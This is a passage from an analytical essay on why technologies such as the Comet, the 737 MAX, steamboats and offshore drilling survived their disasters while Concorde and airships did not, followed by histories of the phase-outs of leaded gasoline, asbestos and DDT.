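The case for blaming an accident is stronger for Concorde than for American reactor orders, which had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Air France's chief executive said that Concorde had made a profit until the crash and none since. British Airways was still running two daily return flights before the crash. The crash took the aircraft out of service for 16 months, so regular customers had to travel another way, and it added the cost of modifications.

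Business travel would have fallen after September 2001 even without the Concorde crash. FlightGlobal reported that premium seat sales overall were down 37%. Until the Iraq war, Air France's Concordes were about half full, much like British Airways', although only Air France had lost an aircraft. The stigma of the crash therefore doesn't explain why Air France's Concordes were nearly empty by 2003.

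The Concordes were also getting old, and nobody was building more. Even without an accident, maintenance would have become more expensive, and the cost would have been spread over fewer aircraft as they wore out. British Airways had hoped for a few more years of service after the modifications, and Lowe thought it could make a profit for several. The crash therefore probably brought retirement forward by some years, but the same 12 aircraft seem unlikely to have been able to fly for decades more.

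Demand for Concorde jumped after the airlines announced its retirement. British Airways sold 1,000 discounted tickets in a day, and Air France's Concorde flights were soon at least 70% full. This is poor evidence of a lasting recovery, because many of those customers wanted to fly on Concorde once before it disappeared. The business had depended on executives who flew repeatedly at full fare.

### Why was no successor ready?

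A new supersonic airliner would have faced most of the problems that limited sales of the first. It would have burned a lot of fuel and been confined mostly to ocean routes, so its makers would have had to recover billions in development costs from few sales. Boeing worked on another design, the High Speed Civil Transport, again largely with government money, and abandoned it before Concorde retired. A company spokesman told American Heritage that "we can't close the price-cost loop".

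Passengers also had a good, though slower, substitute. Eddington said in 2003 that many Concorde customers had already switched to British Airways' first and business class, and he expected to keep the rest. The airline could therefore retire Concorde without losing most of its passengers. Meanwhile, manufacturers had spent decades making ordinary jets more efficient at about 80–85% of the speed of sound. According to Creedy, carrying a passenger one kilometre on Concorde cost about eight times as much as on a Boeing 777.

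## Why do some technologies survive their disasters?

Concorde stopped flying about three years after a crash that killed 113 people. Steamboats, other jet airliners and offshore drilling also had terrible accidents, but people kept using them.

### What a list of abandoned technologies leaves out

A list of abandoned technologies can't show how often disasters end technologies, even if it records which of them had a disaster first. This is a selection problem, because the list omits every technology that had a disaster and stayed in use. Suppose 50 technologies each have a serious accident and people abandon 5 of them. The list would include those 5 but omit the 45 that survived, which are 90% of the technologies that had an accident.

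Even the correct figure of 10% wouldn't show that accidents caused the abandonments. If people also gave up 10% of similar technologies that had no accident, the accidents probably made little difference. A proper study would start with accidents, follow each technology forward, and compare it with others that had none.

We can't estimate the rate from a handful of famous survivors either, since picking cases because they survived is the same mistake in reverse. But these cases show that a disaster isn't enough to end a technology, and comparing them with the passenger airship, which was abandoned, suggests why they survived.

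Whether a technology survives a disaster also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. The Comet 1, an early jet airliner, never returned to airline service after its accidents in 1954, but jet airliners as a class survived and went on to replace propeller aircraft.

### Steamboats became safer while traffic grew

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed an estimated 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) compiled yearly figures for explosions, deaths and travel on the western rivers in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. The totals below are calculated from their figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

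| Period | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 3.0 | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 16.9 | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 28 |

Congress never halted steamboat travel. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a bill proposed an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but it soon failed. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation. The act required inspections twice a year but set no standards for them, and inspectors earned their income from fees paid by boat owners.

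The death rate in the table fell by more than half, but travel was already becoming safer. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 act after allowing for that trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on the boats.

A second act, in 1852, did reduce explosions per person-mile, to about 35% of what the trend would otherwise have given. It required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and it allowed them to license engineers. The 1853 explosion rate was less than a quarter of the researchers' projection from the earlier pattern, but the 1860 rate was more than half of the projection for that year. So the act seems to have brought forward some of the improvement that better equipment would eventually have produced.

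Steamboats stayed in use for decades before their operators understood why boilers exploded. Many people thought that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then blew up. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s, in work that included blowing up boilers in a quarry, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of their report. Passenger traffic still rose from 385 million miles in 1838 to 1.9 billion in 1860, and stagecoaches were probably more dangerous than steamboats.

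### The Comet returned too soon

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people on board, and investigators blamed the weather. Another broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended its Comet passenger flights the next day.

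A committee of engineers considered fire the most likely cause. They modified the Comet to guard against every cause they could imagine, but did not suspect that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how the minister allowed flights to resume on 23 March, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The government then withdrew the certificate that allowed Comets to fly. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, with one break-up for roughly every 8,000 hours.

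Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped in water to simulate the pressure of a flight. It split at the corner of a squarish window after about 3,060 real and simulated flights. De Havilland's test fuselage had lasted 16,000. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the company had already pressurised that fuselage to twice its working pressure, which changed the metal at the window corners and made it last longer. No Comet in passenger service had been pressurised to that level. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

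The tank test pointed to a fault that engineers could fix, although critics could reasonably have blamed jet travel as a whole. Jets had to cruise at around 35,000 feet to be economical, twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the Comet's cabin had to withstand about 50% more pressure than usual. Later Comets had oval windows, and from 1956 British rules required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

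The Comet was out of airline service for four years and came back as the Comet 4. By then it had competition from other jets, including the Boeing 707, which Boeing had designed so that if one part cracked, others could carry the load. De Havilland lost its lead because of the accidents, but airlines that wanted jets could buy them from other manufacturers.

### The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months

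Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes MCAS, a system meant to prevent stalls, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to regain control. Airlines kept flying the MAX after the first crash. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second.

As with the Comet, the long halt came only after another similar accident. A single crash can result from bad weather or a pilot's mistake, but two similar crashes in a small fleet make a design fault much more likely.

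The FAA lifted its grounding order for the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. In *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, Levin (2020) called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), Boeing first rewrote the software to use two flight control computers at once, and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tried out the proposed training on pilots with varied experience of the MAX. AVM reported that airlines also had to separate some of the wiring.

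Boeing had kept building the aircraft, and Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020) put the number awaiting delivery at 450. Airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX in December 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded only the MAX 9s with that type of panel, for about three weeks.

### Drilling resumed in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and injured 17. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The US government halted deepwater drilling on 27 May, which stopped 33 operations, according to *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* (Daly, 2010).

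The government lifted the moratorium on 12 October, before it was due to expire on 30 November. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010) explains that new rules and better equipment had reduced the risks enough. Chief executives had to certify that their companies met the rules, and companies had to show that they could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout. domain-b's *US lifts ban on offshore drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010) attributes the early end to pressure from the oil industry and the Gulf states. Both explanations may be true, since officials under pressure would have been keen to judge the new safety measures sufficient.

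Gulf oil production barely changed in 2010, because the moratorium stopped new drilling but not production from existing wells. According to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Annual Summary of Production for Entire Region* (2025), output fell from 567 million barrels in 2010 to 459 million in 2013. It passed its 2009 level in 2016 and reached 693 million in 2019.

The moratorium can't explain the whole dip. Oil & Gas Journal's *Deepwater Gulf of Mexico rebounding from Macondo* (2013) attributes the limited drilling after the ban ended to slow permits and a weak economy, while Hart Energy's *GoM projects could help reverse production decline* quotes analysts who also cited maintenance and ageing fields. Even BP had returned to the deepwater Gulf by 2015, according to a company presentation, *From Moratorium to 10 Rigs*.

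Production was still growing in 2026. It rose 10% in the first half of the year, mainly because of four new projects, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). However, output reflects investment decisions made years earlier, much as the number of working reactors reflects old orders. At an auction of drilling rights in August, companies bid on less than 1% of the area on offer, as Patteson (2026) reported in *Third Trump Gulf of America offshore oil and gas lease auction draws weak bidding*. This may reflect weak interest in new fields, but the government was holding frequent auctions of huge areas, so companies had little reason to hurry.

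### The airship had few defenders left

On 6 May 1937 the German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Its operator soon withdrew its other passenger airship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, and scheduled airship travel across the Atlantic never resumed.

The *Hindenburg* killed fewer people than the Comet or the 737 MAX. It was filled with hydrogen, which burns easily. Engineers already knew that helium was safer, so switching to it was a credible repair. But the operator couldn't get helium, because the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and refused in 1938 to sell it to Nazi Germany.

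Passenger airships were also in decline before the fire. Britain had given up on them after its R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48, which left Germany as the only country running a passenger service. Few travellers depended on it, since most people crossed the Atlantic by ship. Aeroplanes were improving quickly, and in 1939 the airline Pan Am began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in about a day, compared with two or three days by airship. The *Hindenburg* fire ended passenger airship travel, but aeroplanes would probably have replaced it within a few years anyway.

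### What moves the blame?

After an accident, people may blame a part, a model, an operator or the whole class of technology. Any halt in use usually covers whatever they blame.

| Case | Where most of the blame fell | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Engineers and poorly kept boilers | Nothing |
| Comet | The cabin of one model | That model |
| 737 MAX | The software of one model, and pilot training | That model |
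| Deepwater Horizon | BP and its contractors, and safety in deepwater drilling | All new deepwater drilling |
| *Hindenburg* | Hydrogen, and airships in general | All scheduled passenger airships |

Deepwater Horizon is a partial exception, because the moratorium stopped companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Officials wanted every company to have equipment ready to contain a blowout before they lifted it, which suggests they thought others might be as unprepared as BP.

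A simple comparison shows why the halt tends to follow the blame. Let q be the chance that a whole group of machines shares the fault, H the harm they would do if they share it and keep running, and B the benefit people would lose by stopping them. A halt is worthwhile if

qH > B

The case for halting a technology after a disaster depends on how likely the fault is to be shared, how much harm it would do, and how much harm a halt would do. Suppose an airliner crashes, and there is a 50% chance that every aircraft of that model has the same fault. If they all have it, flying them would do 200 units of harm, so the expected harm is 100. Grounding them would do 20, so regulators should ground the model. The chance that all jets share the fault is only 2%, but flying them would then do 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is again 100, but grounding all jets would do 1,000, so other jets should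 keep flying. If a good substitute reduced the harm from grounding all jets to 50, regulators should ground them too. Officials rarely calculate like this, and frightened voters or powerful companies can change their decisions.

A diagnosable cause lowers q for machines without the fault. Once investigators had traced the Comet crashes to the plane's cabin, airlines had less reason to fear a 707. A credible repair lowers q for the faulty model itself, which allowed the MAX to return. But a repair without a diagnosis may fix the wrong thing, as happened before the Comet was grounded a second time.

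When a technology has several suppliers, it is easier to stop using one model because customers can switch to another. More companies also defend the technology as a whole. Concorde had only one manufacturer, so when Airbus withdrew its support, airlines had no other supersonic aircraft to buy.

Dependence raises B. The Gulf supplied 23% of US crude oil in 2011, according to Energize Weekly (2019), and permanently ending deepwater drilling would have been very expensive. Dependence can also explain why steamboats survived even though no one had diagnosed the cause of their disasters or found a good fix.

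The causes of failure are easier to diagnose in some technologies than in others. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that aircraft are reliable because engineers learn from the service records of many nearly identical jets, not because they can predict failures from tests. To show directly that a part fails only once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for 114,000 years. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide a comparable record. Engineers can therefore learn about thousands of similar aircraft from one crash, while a reactor accident leaves more room to dispute which other reactors are at risk.

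People may also blame a disaster on too narrow a cause. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) argues that accounts explained the disaster in ways that protected confidence in nuclear safety calculations elsewhere. In an older example, critics accused steamboat engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months, of drunkenness and negligence. But most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell and the exposed metal weakened. Separate pumps that worked while the boat was docked came into wide use only in the years before 1852.

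## How were leaded gasoline, asbestos and DDT phased out?

Leaded gasoline, asbestos and the insecticide DDT did most of their harm slowly. Investigators traced the Comet crashes to the corner of a window within months, but a doctor could not tell whether asbestos or cigarettes had caused a patient's lung cancer, and a teacher could not tell which pupils would have done better without lead in the air.

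Researchers find this kind of harm by comparing groups. Suppose a disease kills 10 of every 1,000 people in general and 20 of every 1,000 who worked with a certain dust. The dust caused about half of the workers' deaths, but nobody can say which half. If exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, the share of exposed people's cases that it caused is

(R − 1)/R

This share is 17% if R is 1.2, 50% if R is 2 and 99% if R is 100. It matters in court, where people seeking damages usually have to show that the exposure more likely than not caused their disease. That is easy for someone whose disease is 100 times as common among exposed workers, and very hard for someone with a common illness that exposure makes only slightly more likely.

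### Leaded gasoline and the catalytic converter

In December 1921, chemists at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped an engine's "knock", the violent vibration that comes from burning low-grade fuel. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. According to UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, eleven workers at the factories making the additive soon died, most of them in 1924. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee under the US Surgeon General investigated the danger, and resumed them the next year after the committee found no good grounds for a ban.

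The most visible deaths led only to a short moratorium. The workers who died had handled the concentrated additive, so defenders of leaded gasoline could argue that their deaths did not show that the traces in exhaust were dangerous.

Half a century later, leaded gasoline began to decline, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters rather than because it is poisonous. American carmakers fitted the converters from the 1975 model year to cut other pollutants. As Newell and Rogers (2003) explain in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required most filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974. New cars had to have a filler opening that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. Drivers of older cars could keep using leaded gasoline, so demand for it shrank gradually as those cars wore out. If owners scrap 8% of the old cars each year,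 for example, 43% are still on the road after ten years.

The health evidence became much stronger during those years. Researchers had known since the 1950s that leaded exhaust was toxic. In 1979 a study by the paediatrician Herbert Needleman linked higher lead levels in schoolchildren's teeth to lower IQ and behavioural problems. A national survey then showed that Americans' average blood lead had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the lead in gasoline. That made it hard to argue that paint, food and water were the only important sources. Researchers could see the connection partly because the converter rule had already reduced lead use.

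Refiners had asked the government to drop its limits on lead in gasoline, and in the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing them. Makers of lead additives argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway, while small refiners said they couldn't comply in time. But several large refiners had already paid for equipment that let them use less lead. They realised that strict limits would hurt their smaller competitors more, so they stopped supporting repeal, and the EPA tightened the limits instead.

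| From | Limit on a refinery's average lead content |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon of all gasoline, with looser limits for small refineries |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| January 1996 | Lead additives banned |

Under the 1982 limit, refiners could no longer lower their average by making more unleaded gasoline, although the limit itself looks looser than the previous one.

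The EPA estimated that the 1986 limit on lead in gasoline would bring $7.8 billion in benefits in the first year and cost $608 million. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, an effect of reducing lead that was a fairly recent finding. Without them, the benefits were still about three times the costs, so the case for the limit did not depend on that finding.

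The additive makers were partly right that lead was disappearing anyway. Newell and Rogers report an estimate that the limits on refineries caused 36% of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, and the changing car fleet caused the rest. Still, the limits kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air, and the fleet changed because of an earlier rule, not a spontaneous market trend.

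### How refiners traded lead credits

Refiners that removed lead had to raise their gasoline's octane, or resistance to knock, in some other way. They could blend in other additives or install equipment that rearranged the fuel's molecules. Replacing lead was cheaper for some refineries than for others, so from late 1982 the EPA let refineries that stayed below the lead limit sell the difference as credits.

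Suppose refinery A has modern equipment and refinery B does not. Each makes 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter, with 1.6 grams of lead per gallon. The limit is 1.1 grams, so each must remove 5 million grams of lead or buy credits to cover it.

| | Refinery A | Refinery B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead used before the limit | 16 million g | 16 million g | 32 million g |
| Lead allowed | 11 million g | 11 million g | 22 million g |
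| Cost of removing a gram | 1 cent | 4 cents | |
| Total cost without trading | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Lead used with trading | 6 million g | 16 million g | 22 million g |
| Cost of removing lead with trading | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Credits at 2 cents a gram | Receives $100,000 | Pays $100,000 | |
| Total cost with trading | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The two refineries use the same 22 million grams of lead with or without trading. But with trading, refinery A does all the removal, and both save money. In practice, each additional gram costs more to remove, so A would stop at some point and B would remove some of the lead.

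In 1985 refiners could also bank credits for using less lead than the limit allowed. A refinery that made 10 million gallons with 0.3 grams of lead per gallon when the limit was 0.5 banked 2 million grams. After the limit fell to 0.1, it could use those credits to make another 10 million gallons at 0.3. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected. They earned these credits by cutting lead earlier than required, and then had until the end of 1987 to finish adjusting.

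Traded credits covered about 7% of the lead in use in the summer of 1983 and more than half by the spring of 1987. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but the figure is rough because the EPA never collected full price records.

Trading had a weakness because the limit applied to lead per gallon, not total lead. A service station could buy 100,000 gallons containing 110,000 grams of lead and mix in 10,000 gallons of alcohol. The larger volume raised its allowance to 121,000 grams, so it had 11,000 grams of credits to sell without removing any lead. About 600 such blenders were reporting trades by early 1986, and their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system. Some refiners also claimed credits for gasoline they never made. In 1987, after the agency began auditing suspects, it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

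### From 117 countries to none

By 2002 many rich countries had given up leaded gasoline, but 117 countries still used it, including every country in Africa. That year UNEP helped found a partnership of governments, campaigners and oil companies to end its use. The partnership published a study to counter the belief that unleaded fuel damaged engines, and paid for tests in Ghana and Kenya that found dangerous levels of lead in children's blood. Oil engineers helped African refineries convert. Where refiners refused, UNEP's staff urged governments to import unleaded gasoline instead.

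All of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006, but the remaining countries took another 15 years. Innospec, the last maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria's government announced in September 2020 that the state oil company would stop making leaded gasoline, and by July 2021 the country's filling stations had stopped selling it.

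UNEP credits the partnership with helping 86 countries stop using leaded gasoline. It is hard to say how many would have stopped soon anyway, since imported cars increasingly had catalytic converters. UNEP also cites an estimate that ending leaded gasoline saves 1.2 million lives a year. That number depends on many assumptions about exposure and disease, and the same study estimates that the change prevents 58 million crimes a year, which is much harder to believe.

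The phase-out of leaded gasoline covered road vehicles, but many small piston-engine aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel. Their engines need high octane, and regulators have to approve a replacement before pilots can use it.

### Why did asbestos use collapse without a ban?

Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibres resist fire, wear and corrosion. It was also cheap, and manufacturers put it in floor tiles, water pipes, roofs, brakes and insulation. The table's figures up to 2018 come from Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2021) and later ones from Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2026), both reviews for the US Geological Survey.

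| Year | US consumption of raw asbestos (metric tons) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 20,400 |
| 1920 | 153,000 |
| 1950 | 660,000 |
| 1973 | 803,000 |
| 2000 | 14,600 |
| 2014–2018 (yearly average) | 500 |
| 2021 | 310 |
| 2022 | 290 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 115 |
| 2025 | 50 |

Warnings about asbestos came decades before consumption peaked. British factory inspectors reported in 1930 that many asbestos textile workers had scarred lungs. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1964 Irving Selikoff reported that insulation workers around New York were dying of it at several times the normal rate. Consumption still rose for another nine years. The industry argued that people could use asbestos safely if they controlled the dust, and the International Chrysotile Association says much the same today about chrysotile, the only type still in wide use.

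Asbestos consumption then fell by 98% between 1973 and 2000, or about 14% a year. The EPA lists government bans on sprayed fireproofing in 1973, pipe and block insulation in 1975, and wall patching compounds and artificial fireplace embers in 1977. But insulation of all kinds made up only 6% of the market in 1972, and the bans didn't cover the two largest products, vinyl flooring (31%) and asbestos-cement pipe (27%). By 2000, roofing, gaskets, brakes and clutches accounted for 95% of the remaining consumption, so manufacturers had almost entirely stopped using asbestos in flooring and pipe while those uses were still legal.

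Flanagan attributes the collapse to health and liability problems, which led manufacturers to switch to materials such as glass, steel, cellulose and plastic fibres. Lawsuits increased sharply after *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 federal appeals court decision about an insulation worker. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the start of modern asbestos litigation. Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected.

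Lawsuits do not obviously explain why companies stopped using asbestos. A company has to pay for past exposures whether or not it keeps using asbestos, so only the claims it expects from new sales give it a reason to stop. Suppose asbestos saves a firm $100 a ton compared with a substitute, and each ton has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200,000 claim. The expected claim is $200 a ton, so the firm would save money by switching. But asbestos diseases typically appear decades after exposure. At 5% interest, $200,000 due in 30 years has a present value of about $46,000. That reduces the expected claim to $46 a ton, which is less than the $100 saving, so the firm would have a financial reason to keep using asbestos.

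Liability would have driven companies out of asbestos only if they expected frequent or large claims, or if using it saved them little money. Both are plausible after 1973, when thousands of workers were suing and substitutes were on sale. Insurers and customers also had reasons to avoid asbestos, and tighter government limits on workplace dust made it more expensive to handle. Nobody seems to have measured how much each factor contributed, so the safer conclusion is that liability and health fears together, rather than lawsuits alone, achieved most of the reduction in asbestos use that a ban would have.

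The last US users of asbestos had the hardest time switching. Some chemical plants make chlorine in cells with an asbestos diaphragm, and to replace the asbestos they have to convert to a different kind of cell. These plants accounted for about 35% of US asbestos use in 2010 and all of it by 2015.

### A ban struck down and a ban left standing

In 1989 the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out most asbestos products. Two years later, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of it because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way to reduce the risk. The ban survived only for new uses and five kinds of product, including flooring felt and corrugated paper.

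The ruling did not revive the industry. Output from US asbestos mines fell from a peak of 136,000 tons to 17,000 in 1989 and 6,000 in 1998, according to ATSDR's *Production, Import/Export, Use, and Disposal*. The last mine closed in 2002. Totals in Virta's *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (2006) imply that these mines supplied only about a tenth of the asbestos Americans used, but total consumption also kept falling.

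Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, as Bursick and Hansen (2025) explain in *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*. In 2019 the EPA prohibited companies from restarting abandoned uses, such as vinyl floor tiles, without its review. Until then, restarting them had been legal. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile. Most of the chlorine plants still using asbestos have until 2029 to convert and the rest until 2036, and one nuclear waste site may use asbestos gaskets until 2037. USGS's *Asbestos* (2025) concludes that the 2019 and 2024 rules will effectively end all uses in the United States.

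In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that parts of the asbestos ban might go too far and that it planned to spend about 30 months rewriting the rule. Three weeks later it dropped the plan. Phillis and St. John (2025), in *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*, report that this followed an outcry from opponents of asbestos.

In the continuing lawsuits, chemical industry associations argued that the ban was too strict, while the steelworkers' union, firefighters and public health groups argued that it was too weak. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning proof that the rule injured them or their members. According to Gelman, the industry associations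 had not put evidence in the record of which companies belonged to them, and the union had not named a single exposed worker. The firefighters cited data showing that they get mesothelioma, a cancer closely tied to asbestos, at twice the usual rate, but the judges considered this added risk too speculative to count as an injury.

The ban therefore remains in force, but the court never decided whether it was lawful. If it had, it might have overturned the ban. In September another panel of the same court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*.

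A ban can do little if producers still have buyers. Brazil's supreme court banned asbestos in 2017 and upheld the ruling in 2023, yet the country's only producer sold about 167,000 tons abroad in 2024. Ukraine's health ministry also ordered a ban in 2017, but the justice ministry repealed it the next year out of concern for the construction industry. World consumption of asbestos was still about 930,000 tons in 2025, less than half the 2000 level. Much of it goes into cement pipes and roofing in Asia.

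Ending sales also leaves the old material in place. Americans used about 31.5 million tons of asbestos between 1900 and 2003, and much of it is still in buildings. It poses little danger if nobody disturbs it, but renovation and demolition can release the fibres. Disease often appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Two Years After the EPA Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026). In 2024, half a century after consumption peaked, the EPA linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year.

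### DDT was losing its power before the ban

DDT came into use against malaria in 1943 and protected Allied troops during the Second World War. Farmers then sprayed it on crops because it was cheap and kept killing insects for months. As early as 1946, US government biologists reported that heavy spraying killed fish and birds, and by 1947 houseflies in parts of Europe had become resistant.

Resistance to DDT can spread quickly. Suppose 1 insect in 10,000 carries a gene that protects it, and each spraying kills 90% of the others. Each spraying then makes resistant insects ten times as common relative to the rest. After four sprayings, about half the insects are resistant, so the next spraying kills less than half of the total. Real populations don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because insects fly in from unsprayed fields and the gene may put its carriers at a disadvantage, but farmers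 who relied on DDT could find it failing within a few seasons.

By the EPA's count, American use of DDT peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen to about 13 million by 1971, most of it used on cotton. The decline had already begun when Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described how pesticides build up in soil, water and animals, but the book turned a problem for farmers into a public controversy. The chemical company Monsanto replied with a parody about a country overrun by insects. In 1967 and 1968, researchers in Britain and the United States reported that the eggshells of birds of prey had become thinner since DDT and similar chemicals came into use, which helped explain why the birds were failing to breed.

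Campaigners sued to make the government act on DDT. After months of hearings, an EPA examiner recommended in 1972 that farmers be allowed to keep its essential uses. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him in June and cancelled nearly all uses from the end of the year, with exceptions for public health. DDT use had already fallen by about 84% since 1959. Insect resistance, newer insecticides, public concern and earlier restrictions had all contributed, but the yearly totals don't show how much each one did. The cancellation did force cotton growers to stop using DDT, which they might otherwise have continued for years.

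Other countries followed more slowly. *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2007) reports that DDT use fell from the 1970s, when the newer pyrethroid insecticides arrived, and that farm use ended internationally in the 1980s. Malaria programmes still sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest.

### The malaria exemption

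The Stockholm Convention, a treaty to eliminate long-lasting pollutants, took effect in 2004. It restricts DDT to controlling insects that spread disease, and only where safe, effective and affordable alternatives are unavailable. A country that wants to make or use DDT must join a public register and report every three years. A group of experts meets every two years to judge whether anyone still needs DDT.

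Under this arrangement, countries' use of DDT fell from 6,170 tons in 2008 to 369 tons in 2023, Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues report in *DDT*. Some of the fall in 2009 may reflect a change in data source, but the figures for the later decline come from a single series. India was by far the largest user and said it would stop using DDT in 2025, although it still makes it for export. That leaves Zimbabwe and South Africa as users. South Africa had stopped using DDT once before but went back to it.

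The treaty explains only part of the decline in DDT use. Ethiopia used 1,445 tons of DDT in 2008 and switched to a pyrethroid the next year because its mosquitoes had become resistant. India stopped using DDT against sandflies for the same reason. Malaria programmes also cut back on spraying of all kinds, so the share of people at risk who were protected by indoor spraying with any insecticide fell from 5.3% in 2010 to 1.6% in 2023. Some of the decline in DDT use therefore meant that fewer people were protected by spraying, though many countries were handing out insecticide-treated nets instead.

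Cost is the main obstacle to phasing out DDT completely. Pyrethroids are cheaper than DDT, but many African mosquitoes can survive them. The newest insecticides cost two to four times as much as DDT. Since the chemical is only part of the expense of spraying a house, van den Berg and colleagues estimate that switching to them would raise the cost per person protected by 16–24%. Even that increase matters in South Africa, which pays for its spraying without foreign aid and also needs the money for other diseases.

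### Substitutes, lawsuits and laws

| | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1924 | 1930 | 1946 |
| Main US ban | 1996 | 2024 | 1972 |
| Years between them | 72 | 94 | 26 |
| US use already gone by then | Virtually all | More than 99.9% | About 84% |

DDT went from warning to ban faster than leaded gasoline or asbestos, and one likely reason is that it stopped working. Once insects survived the spray, cotton growers had a reason to stop using DDT, whether or not they were concerned about its harm to birds. Lead and asbestos worked as well as ever, and most of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to use them. For example, drivers saved a few cents a gallon by buying leaded gasoline, and children along the road breathed the exhaust.

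All three had workable substitutes for most uses, and the last to switch were usually those for whom switching was most expensive or difficult. Small refineries lacked the equipment to replace lead, chlorine plants had to convert their cells from asbestos, and southern African malaria programmes faced higher costs. The EPA let refineries buy credits, gave chlorine plants up to 12 years, and left DDT available for public health. The Stockholm Convention later extended the DDT exception worldwide, with conditions.

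Lawsuits for damages mattered most for asbestos, which causes mesothelioma and asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), two diseases that rarely have any other cause. In the formula above, R is very large for both, and the victims were often workers who could name the products they had handled. A child who lost a few IQ points could not show that leaded gasoline was responsible, let alone identify the company that sold it. Nobody could claim damages for a falcon's broken eggs either, so campaigners against DDT went to court to force regulators to act.

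The law also played a different role in each case. For lead, the rule protecting catalytic converters mattered most because it created a guaranteed market for unleaded gasoline 22 years before the ban. For asbestos, the threat of damages caused most of the decline in use, and the ban mainly affected the few remaining users. The government's 1972 cancellation of DDT ended more use than either of the other two bans because farmers were still spraying millions of pounds a year.

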